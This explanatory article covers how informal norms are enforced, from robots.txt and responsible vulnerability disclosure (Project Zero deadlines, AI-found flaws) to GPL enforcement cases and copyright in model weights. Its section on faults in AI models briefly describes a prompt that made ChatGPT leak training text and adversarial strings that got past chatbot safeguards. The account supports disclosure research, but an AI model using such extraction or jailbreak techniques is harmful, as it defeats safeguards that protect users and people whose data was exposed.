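Ziff Davis, which owns the technology sites CNET, PCMag and Mashable, tried this argument against OpenAI, saying that OpenAI had kept copying its articles after it banned GPTBot in robots.txt. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the claim. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a visitor has to apply information or a process, such as a password or a decryption key, to get in. Robots.txt has no such requirement, and the judge compared it to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. He added that a crawler that ignores the file hasn't circumvented anything. The ruling left Ziff Davis free to pursue its main claim, that the copying itself infringed its copyright.

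## Responsible disclosure: enforcement by a publication deadline

A website owner can do little about a crawler that ignores robots.txt except block it. People who find a security flaw in someone else's product have more leverage because they can publish the flaw. Publication embarrasses the maker but also helps attackers, so responsible disclosure gives the maker time to fix the flaw first. For about a decade the usual deadline was 90 days. In November 2026 Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced that they would shorten it, because AI models now find flaws faster than people repair them.

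### Whom to tell

Someone who finds a flaw in a phone's software can report it to the phone's maker, publish it, hand it to a government or sell it. The maker is best placed to repair the flaw but may ignore the report or take legal action. Publishing lets users protect themselves at once, perhaps by switching off the faulty feature, but gives attackers the same details at the same time. A government may alert the maker or keep the flaw for spying. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited one Windows flaw for more than five years, until somebody stole the tool it used. Microsoft repaired the flaw in March 2017, but in May the WannaCry attack used it to hit over 200,000 computers, mostly ones whose owners had not installed the repair.

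Selling a security flaw pays best. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner, while Apple's top reward for reporting an attack on its own products was $1 million. Zerodium's customers were mainly governments, which pay for secrecy because a flaw loses most of its value once the maker repairs it.

### From secrecy to a deadline

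In November 1988 a self-copying program written by a graduate student disabled a large part of the internet. The US Defense Department then funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now called CERT/CC, to coordinate responses to such emergencies. CERT/CC passed reports of software flaws to the makers and generally published nothing until they had a fix. With no deadline, makers could take as long as they liked. In November 1993 an impatient researcher, Scott Chasin, started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted flaws in full, often with working attack code.

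The policy that rain forest puppy posted to Bugtraq in June 2000 fell between these two practices. He did not intend to impose it on anyone but promised to follow it in all his own disclosures. ILIAS, an open-source learning platform, reproduces a version under which a finder could publish if the maker went five working days without communicating. If the maker kept in touch and gave good reasons for delay, the finder was supposed to wait. A University of Fribourg chronology cites a criticism that the policy let the finder alone decide whether to publish attack tools as well.

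In October 2000, CERT/CC stopped keeping reported flaws secret indefinitely and began publishing them 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*, a guide for people writing their own policies, still uses 45 days as the sample figure. Software makers disliked such deadlines. In 2001, Scott Culp of Microsoft blamed researchers who published attack code for helping the people who wrote recent worms, and called the practice "information anarchy".

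In February 2002, two researchers, Christey and Wysopal, tried to make the norm official by submitting a draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (2002), to the Internet Engineering Task Force. They complained that people followed "unwritten or informal guidelines" which others did not know about or deliberately ignored. McWilliams (2002) reported that they withdrew the draft within weeks because members of the task force thought it did not belong there "since it does not deal with technical protocols". The disclosure norm thus did not get the kind of standard that robots.txt later received, and finders kept setting their own deadlines.

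Google's Project Zero had the most influence on the number. Google set up this team in July 2014 to look for unknown flaws in any widely used product, including Google's own. Each report it sent included the notice "This bug is subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline," according to Project Zero (2019). In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the repair, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft objected that its customers would suffer for a point of principle. A month later Project Zero introduced a short period of grace, the first of several changes:

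| From | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| 2014 | When a repair is out, or on day 90 |
| 2015 | The same, with up to 14 days' grace if a repair is imminent |
| 2020 | Day 90, even if the repair came earlier |
| 2021 | 30 days after the repair, or on day 90 if there is none |
| 2025 | The same, but it announces within a week that a flaw exists |
| 13 November 2026 | Day 90, repaired or not, with no grace |
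| 2 February 2027 | Day 60 |
| 3 January 2028 | Day 30 |

Flaws that attackers are already using have a much shorter deadline, seven days according to Willis (2020). In its changes before 2026, the team tried to balance the time makers take to write a repair with the time users take to install it, because a repair protects nobody until it is installed. In its first five years, the team concentrated on getting makers to write repairs faster. The 30 days it added in 2021 were meant to give businesses time to install them (ITPro, *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*).

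### One flaw, day by day

On 8 July 2026 Project Zero reported a flaw in Xclipse, Samsung's line of graphics processors for phones. The dates come from Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, and the steps follow the policy then in force:

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 July | Project Zero sends Samsung a technical description and the 90-day notice |
| About 7 | 15 July | It publishes the maker's name, the product and the deadline, but no details |
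| 89 | 5 October | Samsung repairs the flaw |
| 90 | 6 October | Without a repair, the details would have become public |
| 119 | 4 November | The 30 days for installing the repair run out, and the details can be published |

The public notice in the first week was new in 2025. Willis (2025) described its aim as transparency, since companies that build Samsung's parts into their own products could learn that a repair was coming. Samsung met the deadline with one day to spare. It repaired a second Xclipse flaw on the same date, but Project Zero had reported that flaw five days before the first, so the repair was four days late. Samsung probably released the two repairs together, and the deadline may well have determined the date.

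Suppose a repair costs $50,000 in engineers' time, and an attack through the flaw would cost the maker $1 million in lost customers and cleanup. While the flaw stays private, the chance of an attack within a year might be 2%. The expected cost of waiting is then $20,000, so the maker saves money by not repairing the flaw. If publication raises the chance to 30%, the expected cost rises to $300,000, and the maker is better off paying for the repair before the deadline. The maker in this example counts only its own losses, but most of the harm from an attack usually falls on users, which is why makers tend to repair too little when nobody presses them.

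The researcher who finds a flaw also loses little by carrying out the threat to publish it. In Axelrod's norms game, players who punished others lost points and gradually died out, but a researcher who publishes a flaw gets a conference talk and perhaps a job offer. And anyone can tell from the date whether the maker met the deadline.

The same rewards tempt researchers to publish early. They hold back mainly because they expect to deal with the maker again. Makers thank patient researchers by name in their security notices, and many pay a "bug bounty" for reporting a flaw, on condition that the finder keeps the flaw secret until it is repaired. Colleagues also blame a researcher whose published details are used in an attack, with good reason, because a published flaw hurts the maker's customers first, much as the Usenet Death Penalty hurt subscribers who had never sent spam.

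### Does the threat speed up repairs?

The economist Ashish Arora and colleagues tested this with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that then ran Bugtraq. They estimated in a 2010 paper that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. Open-source projects were quicker than companies that kept their code secret, and makers responded faster to severe flaws. Disclosure was not randomly assigned, so flaws that became public early may have differed from the others in ways the records don't capture, though a second data set gave consistent results.

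An earlier study by Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang measured the harm using computers set up to attract and record attacks. When a maker repaired a previously unknown flaw, attacks on it spiked and then declined. The spike occurred because publishing the repair disclosed the flaw to anyone able to compare the old code with the new.

Project Zero's own figures fit the first result. Makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. They fixed 351 of the 376 flaws it had reported since 2019 under the standard deadline. The team credits the deadline with part of this, but it can't show what the same companies would have done without one, and many of them were improving their updates anyway.

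Makers repaired 57 flaws in 2026, up to 3 November, in an average of 48 days, and only three repairs took more than 90. Another six flaws had passed the deadline without a repair, five of them in Google's own Android or Pixel products. Project Zero lists its employer's failures too, which makes its threat to publish more believable to other companies, but the list also shows that a deadline does not always work, even on a firm that can easily afford the repair.

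### Lawyers, early publishers and sellers

Some organizations went to court to stop researchers from disclosing flaws. In July 2005 Michael Lynn was due to describe a way to take over Cisco's internet routers at a conference in Las Vegas. His employer, a security company, told him not to, and Cisco had workers cut his pages out of the printed proceedings. Lynn resigned, gave the talk and was sued by both companies the same day. He settled by agreeing never to discuss the attack again. In 2008 Boston's transit authority persuaded a federal judge to stop three MIT students from presenting flaws in its fare cards. Another judge lifted the order ten days later. By then the students' slides were already public, partly through the authority's own court filing.

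Researchers broke the norm too. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer acting on his own, published a flaw in Windows XP five days after telling Microsoft. He said Microsoft would not commit to a fix within 60 days. Microsoft later counted more than 10,000 computers attacked through the flaw. Ormandy's reputation survived, and he became a founding member of Project Zero, so the penalty for publishing early was not severe, at least for someone with rare skills.

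Selling a flaw is much harder to punish because nobody outside the deal sees it. The incentives that keep a researcher patient, such as credit, reputation and further dealings with the maker, don't apply to a seller who stays anonymous. Bug bounties compete with brokers on price and keep many honest researchers from selling to them, but even a maker that pays $1 million can't outbid every government.

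### What governments made of it

The first lasting formal text was ISO/IEC 29147, a 2014 international standard on receiving vulnerability reports and publishing advisories. It set no specific number of days for disclosure and bound only those who adopted it. In September 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a binding order requiring civilian federal agencies to publish disclosure policies within 180 days and promise not to take legal action against people who followed them in good faith. Much like the researchers' own norm, the order let agencies ask a finder to stay silent for a reasonable, limited time but not otherwise restrict publication.

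In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law over good-faith security research, meaning testing designed to avoid harm and improve security. The policy doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet, and it doesn't stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or companies from suing.

China, by contrast, has required makers since September 2021 to report any flaw they learn of to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Finders may not normally publish before the maker has a repair, release attack tools, or give unpublished flaws to foreigners other than the maker. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division followed the older norm and told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about Log4Shell, a flaw in its widely used logging program.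 The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. In 2023 the Atlantic Council, an American research group, reported that the ministry shares the flaws it collects with bodies tied to China's intelligence service.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires only makers to report, and they must report only severe incidents and flaws that attackers already use. This duty began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the rest of the act applies, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. For a flaw, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the maker needs "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The maker then has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notice, and 14 days from the release of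 a repair or workaround to send a final report. Makers send all of these through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which describes it in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

| | Researchers' norm | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which flaws | Any | Any the maker learns of | Those attackers already use |
| Who hears first | The maker | The maker, then the ministry within 48 hours | National response teams and ENISA, within 24 hours of the maker learning of attacks |
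| Can the finder publish without a repair? | Yes, after the deadline | Normally not | Yes |

In an open letter of October 2023, while the act was still being negotiated, more than 50 security experts objected to its 24-hour reporting deadline. They warned that dozens of government bodies would hold a running list of unrepaired flaws, which those governments' spies might use or thieves might steal. They also feared that makers would become wary of researchers whose reports could trigger the duty to notify governments. They proposed that makers report a flaw within 72 hours of having a repair, and that the law forbid governments from using the reports for surveillance or attacks.

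Supporters of the duty replied that attackers already know about any flaw it covers, and that national teams can't warn hospitals or power companies about an attack they haven't heard of. Legislators also addressed some of the objections in the final text. The first warning needs almost no technical detail, a response team can delay passing a report on, and the act does not treat a researcher's good-faith test as an attack. But a flaw that one spy agency is using against a few dissidents is not known to attackers in general. A second government that hears of it could use it too, and the act does not ban this. The scheme has been running for less than three months, so it is too early to tell whether the warnings protect anyone or leak.

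### False reports, then too many true ones

AI first strained the norm by filling inboxes with reports of flaws that did not exist. The volunteer project curl, which maintains a program that transfers data on billions of devices, paid a bounty for real flaws. People began using chatbots to write plausible reports in the hope of collecting it. A false report took minutes to produce and hours to refute, the same imbalance that made spam profitable.

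LWN, a Linux news site, describes several sanctions that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, tried. He added a form that required reporters to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return under a new name the next day. Public ridicule worked somewhat better. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that he ended the bounty after seven submissions arrived within 16 hours in January 2026. This removed the gain from sending worthless reports, but also a reward for honest finders. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good reports written with AI help, according to a Swedish news report that Tsai quotes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

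Within months the models were good enough to reverse the problem. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws, language models' scores rose from under 20% early in 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from general release, so that they could repair their software before others had comparable tools. In the first weeks the organisations found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla repaired 271 in one version of Firefox.

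Partners could repair their own code. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself, and there the repairs lagged far behind. These are the figures that Anthropic gave for its Claude models on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
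| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

Of the reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside check, some at the maintainers' request. Only 12% of the reported flaws have a known fix, though this understates the work done because some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But by May maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of people, and some asked it to report more slowly.

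Outsiders doubted the numbers. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of publishing details. Later in the year, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the public records. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers had repaired 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity's employer sells information about flaws, but he worked from Anthropic's ledger. His figures weaken the claims about severity more than the claims about the number of flaws, since the outside firms confirmed 94% of what they checked.

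Publication, the norm's own sanction, also failed here. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, and all of them had passed their 90th day by 20 August. With only 629 known repairs by November, hundreds of unrepaired flaws must have outlasted the deadline, even after allowing for reports that proved mistaken. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some overdue high and critical flaws, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. This was merciful, and probably right for users. The $50,000 example assumed that a maker could do the repair but preferred not to, whereas a volunteer with forty reports and a day job cannot respond to the threat of publication, however much the flaw matters.

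### When a secret lasts two days

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects users only if nobody else finds it in that time. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private stock of undisclosed flaws and estimated that outsiders rediscovered 5.7% of them in a year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is about 1.4%. If many people were running similar AI models over the same code and the chance were 2% each day, it would be 1 − 0.98⁹⁰, or 84%, over 90 days and 45% over 30.

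Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, may have seen even higher rates for some flaws. In May 2026 Willy Tarreau said they had received up to three separate reports of the same flaw within two days. Linus Torvalds, the project's leader, had proposed treating any flaw that ordinary AI tools find as public, because such a flaw "pretty much by definition IS NOT SECRET." Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, thought this "only 99.9% true", since a skilled user might get a tool to find something others would miss, and he wanted to leave room for exceptions. Tom's Hardware reports that the project adopted the rule anyway. Maintainers of other software also had doubts about keeping AI-found flaws secret. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, collected examples, including three widely used DNS servers, the programs that look up internet addresses.

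Linux developers have never favored long embargoes, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* allows a finished fix to stay private for only seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Even a few days can now be too long. After a researcher named Hyunwoo Kim agreed to a five-day embargo with Linux distributors over a flaw called Dirty Frag, others who had found it independently broke the embargo within hours, according to The Decoder. The same article describes an AI model that turned a published fix into a working attack in 30 minutes, a job that used to take experienced engineers days.

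Project Zero and Anthropic both responded with shorter deadlines but disagree on how to apply them. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, sets one deadline for every flaw, because severity affects how much damage a flaw does, not how soon attackers find it. Anthropic will allow 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports it sends from January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets it add 14 days for a maker that is making progress. After a repair, Anthropic normally waits another 30 days before it publishes the technical details. Silvanovich has abolished that wait, arguing that attackers can work out a flaw from its repair almost at once and that users who believe it is still secret are worse off. If the 30-minute figure is typical, she is right about capable attackers. Anthropic's wait can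 still slow down less capable ones.

Makers gave Silvanovich several reasons for going slowly. Sudden changes would expose users while companies were still reorganising. Staff might also rush to repair a flaw with a Project Zero deadline ahead of a worse one without. And a company that knows it can't meet a deadline may stop trying. That last worry is serious, because a penalty the company can't avoid gives it no reason to hurry. On Project Zero's list up to 3 November, makers had repaired 19 flaws within 30 days, while another 66 had taken longer or were still open after 30 days. A 30-day rule would therefore have made more than three-quarters of these flaws public before they were repaired, including the Xclipse flaw, which would have been public for 59 days before its repair. Companies would presumably work faster under a shorter deadline, and Silvanovich has given them until 2028 to adapt.

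OpenAI's approach leaves more to software maintainers. Its five-stage plan for flaws found by AI, drawn from work with the programming language PHP, lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. Governments have said little on the question. A 2026 US executive order covers how officials should assess models' hacking ability but creates no process for reporting the flaws those models find, as the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) points out.

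### Faults in AI models

Some people have applied the old norm to faults in the models themselves. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a single word forever, would eventually print passages of its training text, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August, waited 90 days and published on 28 November.

Most cases fit less neatly. A model that gives dangerous medical advice has no security flaw in the usual sense, so a company's security team may reject the report. One fault can also affect several companies. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published strings of near-gibberish, developed on freely available models, that also got past the safeguards of commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Telling one company would have left the others exposed. Developers can't always fix a fault, either. Retraining may only make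 it rarer, and it remains in any copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a way to adapt the norm to AI. Finders would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of good conduct. Developers would accept reports about all kinds of faults and promise not to sue finders who follow the rules or suspend their accounts. A shared centre, much like CERT/CC, would pass each report to every company it affects. Protection from suspension matters because developers' terms of use often forbid the probing that finds faults, and testers need accounts to do it.

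Developers have taken up parts of this. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got past all of GPT-5's safeguards on biology questions, and other developers have run similar contests. In January 2026 HackerOne, which manages bug bounties, published a standard promise that companies can make to good-faith testers of AI systems. The law has changed less. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for people who bypass technical protections to study AI models for faults such as bias. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten American state bills on advanced AI and found that none protects researchers who use AI models in their work.

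OpenAI's contest also required testers to apply for a place and sign a confidentiality agreement covering whatever they found. Unlike Project Zero, the testers had no set publication date to hold the company to.

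## Open-source licences: a community norm with copyright behind it

Open-source programmers who find their own code in somebody else's product can threaten a copyright lawsuit, much as a researcher who finds a flaw in a product can threaten to publish it. They seldom sue. Most disputes end after a few letters, which companies answer partly because a judge could order them to stop selling the product. AI developers now attach similar-looking licences to their models, but it is doubtful whether those are enforceable under copyright law.

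### Turning a custom of sharing into a condition

An author owns the copyright in a program from the moment of writing it. Other people need the author's permission to copy, change or distribute it, and a licence grants that permission on certain terms. Anyone who breaks the terms loses the permission and infringes copyright. Stallman used copyright, which lets an author forbid copying, to make other people allow it. Under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2), which covers the Linux kernel, a violator's rights under the licence end automatically.

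The Linksys WRT54G, a home router that went on sale in late 2002, shows what this can achieve. Buyers discovered that it ran Linux and that Linksys had not published the source code. Programmers and the Free Software Foundation (FSF), the non-profit that Stallman founded, pressed the company to release the code, which it did in 2003. Volunteers used it to start OpenWrt, replacement software that now runs on routers from many manufacturers.

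Linksys could instead have built the router on NetBSD, an operating system with a permissive licence, meaning one that allows almost any use as long as the authors' notice stays in place. Its duties would have been much lighter:

| What the maker does | With Linux (copyleft) | With NetBSD (permissive) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the software and runs it only on its own machines | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
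| Sells the router with the software unchanged | Must supply the source code or a written offer of it | Must reproduce the copyright notice and disclaimer |
| Improves the software and sells the router | Must also release the improvements, under the GPL | May keep the improvements secret |
| Adds a separate program of its own | May keep that program secret | May keep that program secret |

Lawyers still argue about how separate a program has to be from copyleft code to fall outside its licence. Permissive licences don't require companies to send improvements back, but companies often do, either out of good manners or because it is tiresome to keep reapplying private changes to each new version. No one can sue them if they stop.

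The strength of a copyright threat depends on whether a court treats the licence's terms as conditions or as promises. Someone who fails to meet a condition never had permission to copy, and a court can order the copying to stop. If the terms are promises, breaking them means owing the other side its financial loss, which may be nothing for a program given away free.

American courts faced this choice in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. Robert Jacobsen, a physicist at Berkeley, ran a volunteer project that wrote software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of its files into a commercial product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes, all of which the licence required. A district judge ruled that this was at most a breach of contract. In August 2008 the appeals court disagreed, holding that the licence's phrase "provided that"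 created conditions, so breaking them could infringe copyright. The court added that authors who charge nothing still have economic interests in receiving credit and improvements. Katzer settled in 2010 and agreed to pay $100,000. The project used the Artistic License, not the GPL, but most open-source licences contain similar wording.

### Letters first

*Understanding The Complexity of Copyleft Defense* (Kuhn, 2017) dates the first enforcement of the GPL to 1989. NeXT, the computer company Steve Jobs founded after leaving Apple, had extended Stallman's compiler to handle another programming language and did not want to release the source code for its additions. Stallman objected, and NeXT gave way without a lawsuit. Kuhn, who has spent much of his career enforcing the GPL, says that very few projects enforce it and that most ignore violations or "simply beg violators to comply." Advocacy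 groups that take up a case usually settle it out of court, as the National Law Review noted.

In 2004 Harald Welte, a Berlin programmer who helped lead the project behind Linux's firewall, Netfilter, lost patience with companies that sold devices containing Netfilter without honouring its licence, and he founded gpl-violations.org to pursue them (Rijo, 2026, *Harald Welte wins European SFS Award*). Violations were fairly easy to detect, because volunteers could download a router's software update and search it for messages that appear in known open-source programs.

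That spring a Munich court ordered the Dutch company Sitecom to stop distributing a router containing Netfilter unless it complied with the GPL. The judges reasoned that if the licence were invalid, Sitecom would have had no permission to copy the program at all. This is one reason few companies have challenged the GPL's validity.

In September 2007 the Software Freedom Law Center, a non-profit law firm, filed the first American suit, against Monsoon Multimedia over BusyBox, a bundle of small standard tools found in many Linux devices. FOSS Force's *Judge Signals Win for Software Freedom Conservancy in Vizio GPL Case* (2025) reports that Monsoon settled about a month later, agreeing to publish the source, tell its customers about their rights, appoint a compliance officer and pay an undisclosed sum. Suits against Xterasys and Verizon were also settled, according to FOSS Force. In December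 2009 BusyBox's side sued 14 companies at once. One of them, the television maker Westinghouse Digital, stopped defending itself, and in 2010 a judge awarded $90,000 in damages and ordered it to hand over its unsold infringing sets.

Rob Landley, one of the BusyBox developers who had sued, came to regret the lawsuits. He complained that they had not brought BusyBox any useful code and had led companies to avoid the GPL. He went on to work on Toybox, a permissively licensed replacement, which Google adopted for Android. His complaint suggests that when offenders can switch to something else, a harsh penalty may drive them away instead of making them comply.

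Lawsuits can also fail. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, sued the software company VMware in Hamburg in 2015 with support from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a New York non-profit that gives open-source projects legal and administrative help. He lost there and on appeal because the courts found that he had not shown precisely which of his own contributions VMware had used. Thousands of people have written parts of Linux, so this requirement is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to enforce its licence alone.

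### The enforcer who wanted money

In October 2015 the Conservancy and the FSF published the Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement, which built on guidelines the FSF had drawn up in 2001 (Software Freedom Conservancy, *Conservancy and FSF Publish Principles of Copyleft Enforcement*, 2015). Under the Principles, an enforcer should aim mainly to get the company to comply, sue only as a last resort, and never make money the priority. A company that corrects its mistake should get its rights back. The two organisations deliberately left out a fixed series of steps, arguing that violations vary and "rigidity impedes success" (Software Freedom Conservancy, 2015).

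The Principles are themselves an informal, non-binding norm about how to use a legal power. Any programmer who owns the copyright in a substantial piece of Linux can take a violator to court without asking the other copyright holders, which makes sanctions easier to impose but also lets one person misuse them.

Patrick McHardy later headed the Netfilter team that Welte had helped lead. From about 2014 he pursued companies in Germany, reportedly dozens, over Linux code in their products. Under German law, a copyright holder can ask an infringer to sign a declaration promising not to infringe again and to pay a set sum for each repeat. Many companies signed, because their first mistake was small and a court case would have cost more. According to lawyers and developers who followed the cases, he would then point to another fault in the same company's products, such as a missing copy of the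 licence, and demand the payment.

If the declaration sets €10,000 per repeat violation and the company sells five products with the same missing file, the second letter could cost it €50,000, even though nobody has lost anything and the company could fix the problem in an afternoon. Törbel's official also kept half of each fine, but the villagers had set the fines and could see what he was doing. McHardy's payments came from private agreements with secret terms.

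His colleagues used the sanctions available to them. In June 2016 the Netfilter core team suspended him and endorsed the Principles. The following month the Conservancy, which calls enforcement "difficult diplomacy," publicly discussed his conduct in *The Importance of Following Community-Oriented Principles in GPL Enforcement Work*. Others in free software feared being seen as a branch of the copyright industry. "We are not and we never were copyright maximalists," the speaker said in the Software Freedom Law Center's 2016 speech *Whither (Not Wither) Copyleft*.

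McHardy kept his copyright after his suspension, so kernel developers also tried to soften the licence terms he had relied on. Under GPLv2, a company's rights end with the first violation, and strictly it needs every author's forgiveness to get them back. Under GPLv3, released in 2007, a company that stops violating regains its rights if no author complains within 60 days, and a first offender who fixes the fault within 30 days of a complaint keeps them. In October 2017 more than 100 kernel developers signed a statement extending these terms to their own code in Linux. Red Hat, Facebook, Google and IBM made a similar promise the next month. McHardy had not signed, so the statement did not bind him, but it isolated him.

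At a hearing in Cologne in March 2018, judges expressed doubts about Patrick McHardy's claim against the device maker Geniatech, and he withdrew it. Netfilter developers later took him to court themselves. Under a settlement announced in January 2022, nobody may bring an enforcement action over Netfilter code without a majority vote of the active core team. The settlement came almost six years after his suspension, and it ended through litigation a dispute that litigation had started.

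### A television buyer sues

Vizio sells cheap televisions and earned most of its gross profit in 2022 from advertising and data about viewers, as Rijo notes. Its sets run on Linux and other copyleft software. The Conservancy had received reports about them since 2012, bought one in April 2018 and wrote to Vizio that August, according to *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*, a talk by Gingerich, the Conservancy's director of compliance. Vizio sent source code six times, and each time the Conservancy replied that it was incomplete, according to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial*. In October 2021 the Conservancy sued Vizio in a California state court, asking for the code but no money.

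The suit was unusual because the Conservancy sued as a customer. Copyright belongs to authors, so a buyer cannot sue for infringement. The Conservancy argued in *SFC v Vizio Complaint* (2021) that the GPL is also a contract, an ordinary exchange of promises in which Vizio got permission to use the software and promised to supply the source. On this argument, the person who buys the television is a third-party beneficiary, somebody outside a contract who may enforce it because the parties meant it to benefit them. In the same way, a widow can claim on a life insurance policy that her husband signed.

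If the argument succeeds, anyone who has bought a device could enforce the licence, rather than only a few thousand programmers. Vizio tried to move the case to federal court as a copyright matter, but a federal judge sent it back in May 2022, as LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* reports. In December 2023 the state judge refused to end the case early in Vizio's favour. heise's *TV Software* says the 2023 rulings established that buyers can enforce the GPL, but the rulings only let the claim go forward.

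According to Software Freedom Conservancy's *People are talking about the Vizio suit!* (2025), Judge Sandy Leal indicated in early December 2025 that she was leaning towards the Conservancy on a narrower point. She thought that a customer who accepts the offer of source code displayed on Vizio's televisions might form a contract by doing so. On 23 December she ruled for Vizio on a different question. GPLv2 counts the "scripts used to control compilation and installation" as part of the source code. Leal found that this obliges Vizio to provide code that people can change and use elsewhere, but not to let them reinstall modified versions on the same television with every feature intact and the set working properly. She did not address whether a maker must allow reinstallation that disables some of the set's functions. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio ruling on General Public License compliance* (2026)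 notes that GPLv3 expressly requires installation information, including keys, for consumer products.

Linus Torvalds welcomed the ruling the next day. In his post *GPLv2 affirmation*, he criticised Vizio for withholding the source code, but he was angrier with the Conservancy, which he accused of trying to stretch the licence to cover hardware. He holds that GPLv2 governs software and that a maker may lock its own device, for instance by having it refuse software without the maker's digital signature.

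The Software Freedom Conservancy replied that it had never asked for what the judge refused. Its *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) compared the television to a Windows laptop, whose owner expects to be able to install Linux but does not expect Microsoft Word to keep working afterwards. Staff also told Torvalds that the kernel was one of 26 copyleft programs on the sets, and that Vizio's releases were still incomplete.

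The court papers don't wholly support either account. The ruling quotes the Conservancy's request for files that let a skilled person install the program on the same device with "all features of the original program" intact. That is close to what Vizio described, though "the program" could mean the open-source part alone. Corbet (2026), in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, observes that the complaint never mentions signing keys but lists benefits, such as removing surveillance features, that a buyer can't have without them. He also explains that the Conservancy defended a claim it says it never made because Vizio had asked the judge to throw out part of the case, and no competent lawyer could have left that unopposed.

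The quarrel reflects a choice about how much to demand. Corbet thinks that if Linux had moved to GPLv3, much of the industry that pays for its development would have gone elsewhere. Torvalds kept the gain from defecting small by asking for less, but this makes compliance harder to check. Heise asks how buyers who cannot install even the unmodified code can tell that it is the code the television actually runs.

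The trial should have begun in January 2026, but another jury case before the same judge overran. In February Leal ordered that a jury should decide the two main questions: whether buyers can enforce the GPL, and whether Vizio's on-screen offer became a contract with the Conservancy. On the second, the two sides disagree about who made the request and when, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*. The court set the trial for 10 August 2026. No verdict had been reported by mid-November, when Rijo described the case as still pending. The Conservancy had expected a ruling three to six months after the trial ended, according to Slashdot's *Yearslong Fight Over Users' Right To Tweak Smart TV Software* (2026). Five years after the suit began, it therefore remains unsettled in California who may enforce the GPL.

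### Who owns a model's weights?

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions. People choose the training data and design the network, but an automated process sets the weights. American copyright protects original human expression, not effort alone. In 1991 the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory, however much work had gone into it, and in 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author.

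Copyright protects compiled programs, even though a machine produces them, because they are translations of code a person wrote. Model weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote. A developer might claim some protection for its selection of training data or, in Europe, under a separate right that rewards investment in databases, but neither claim fits well because the weights are not a collection of the data.

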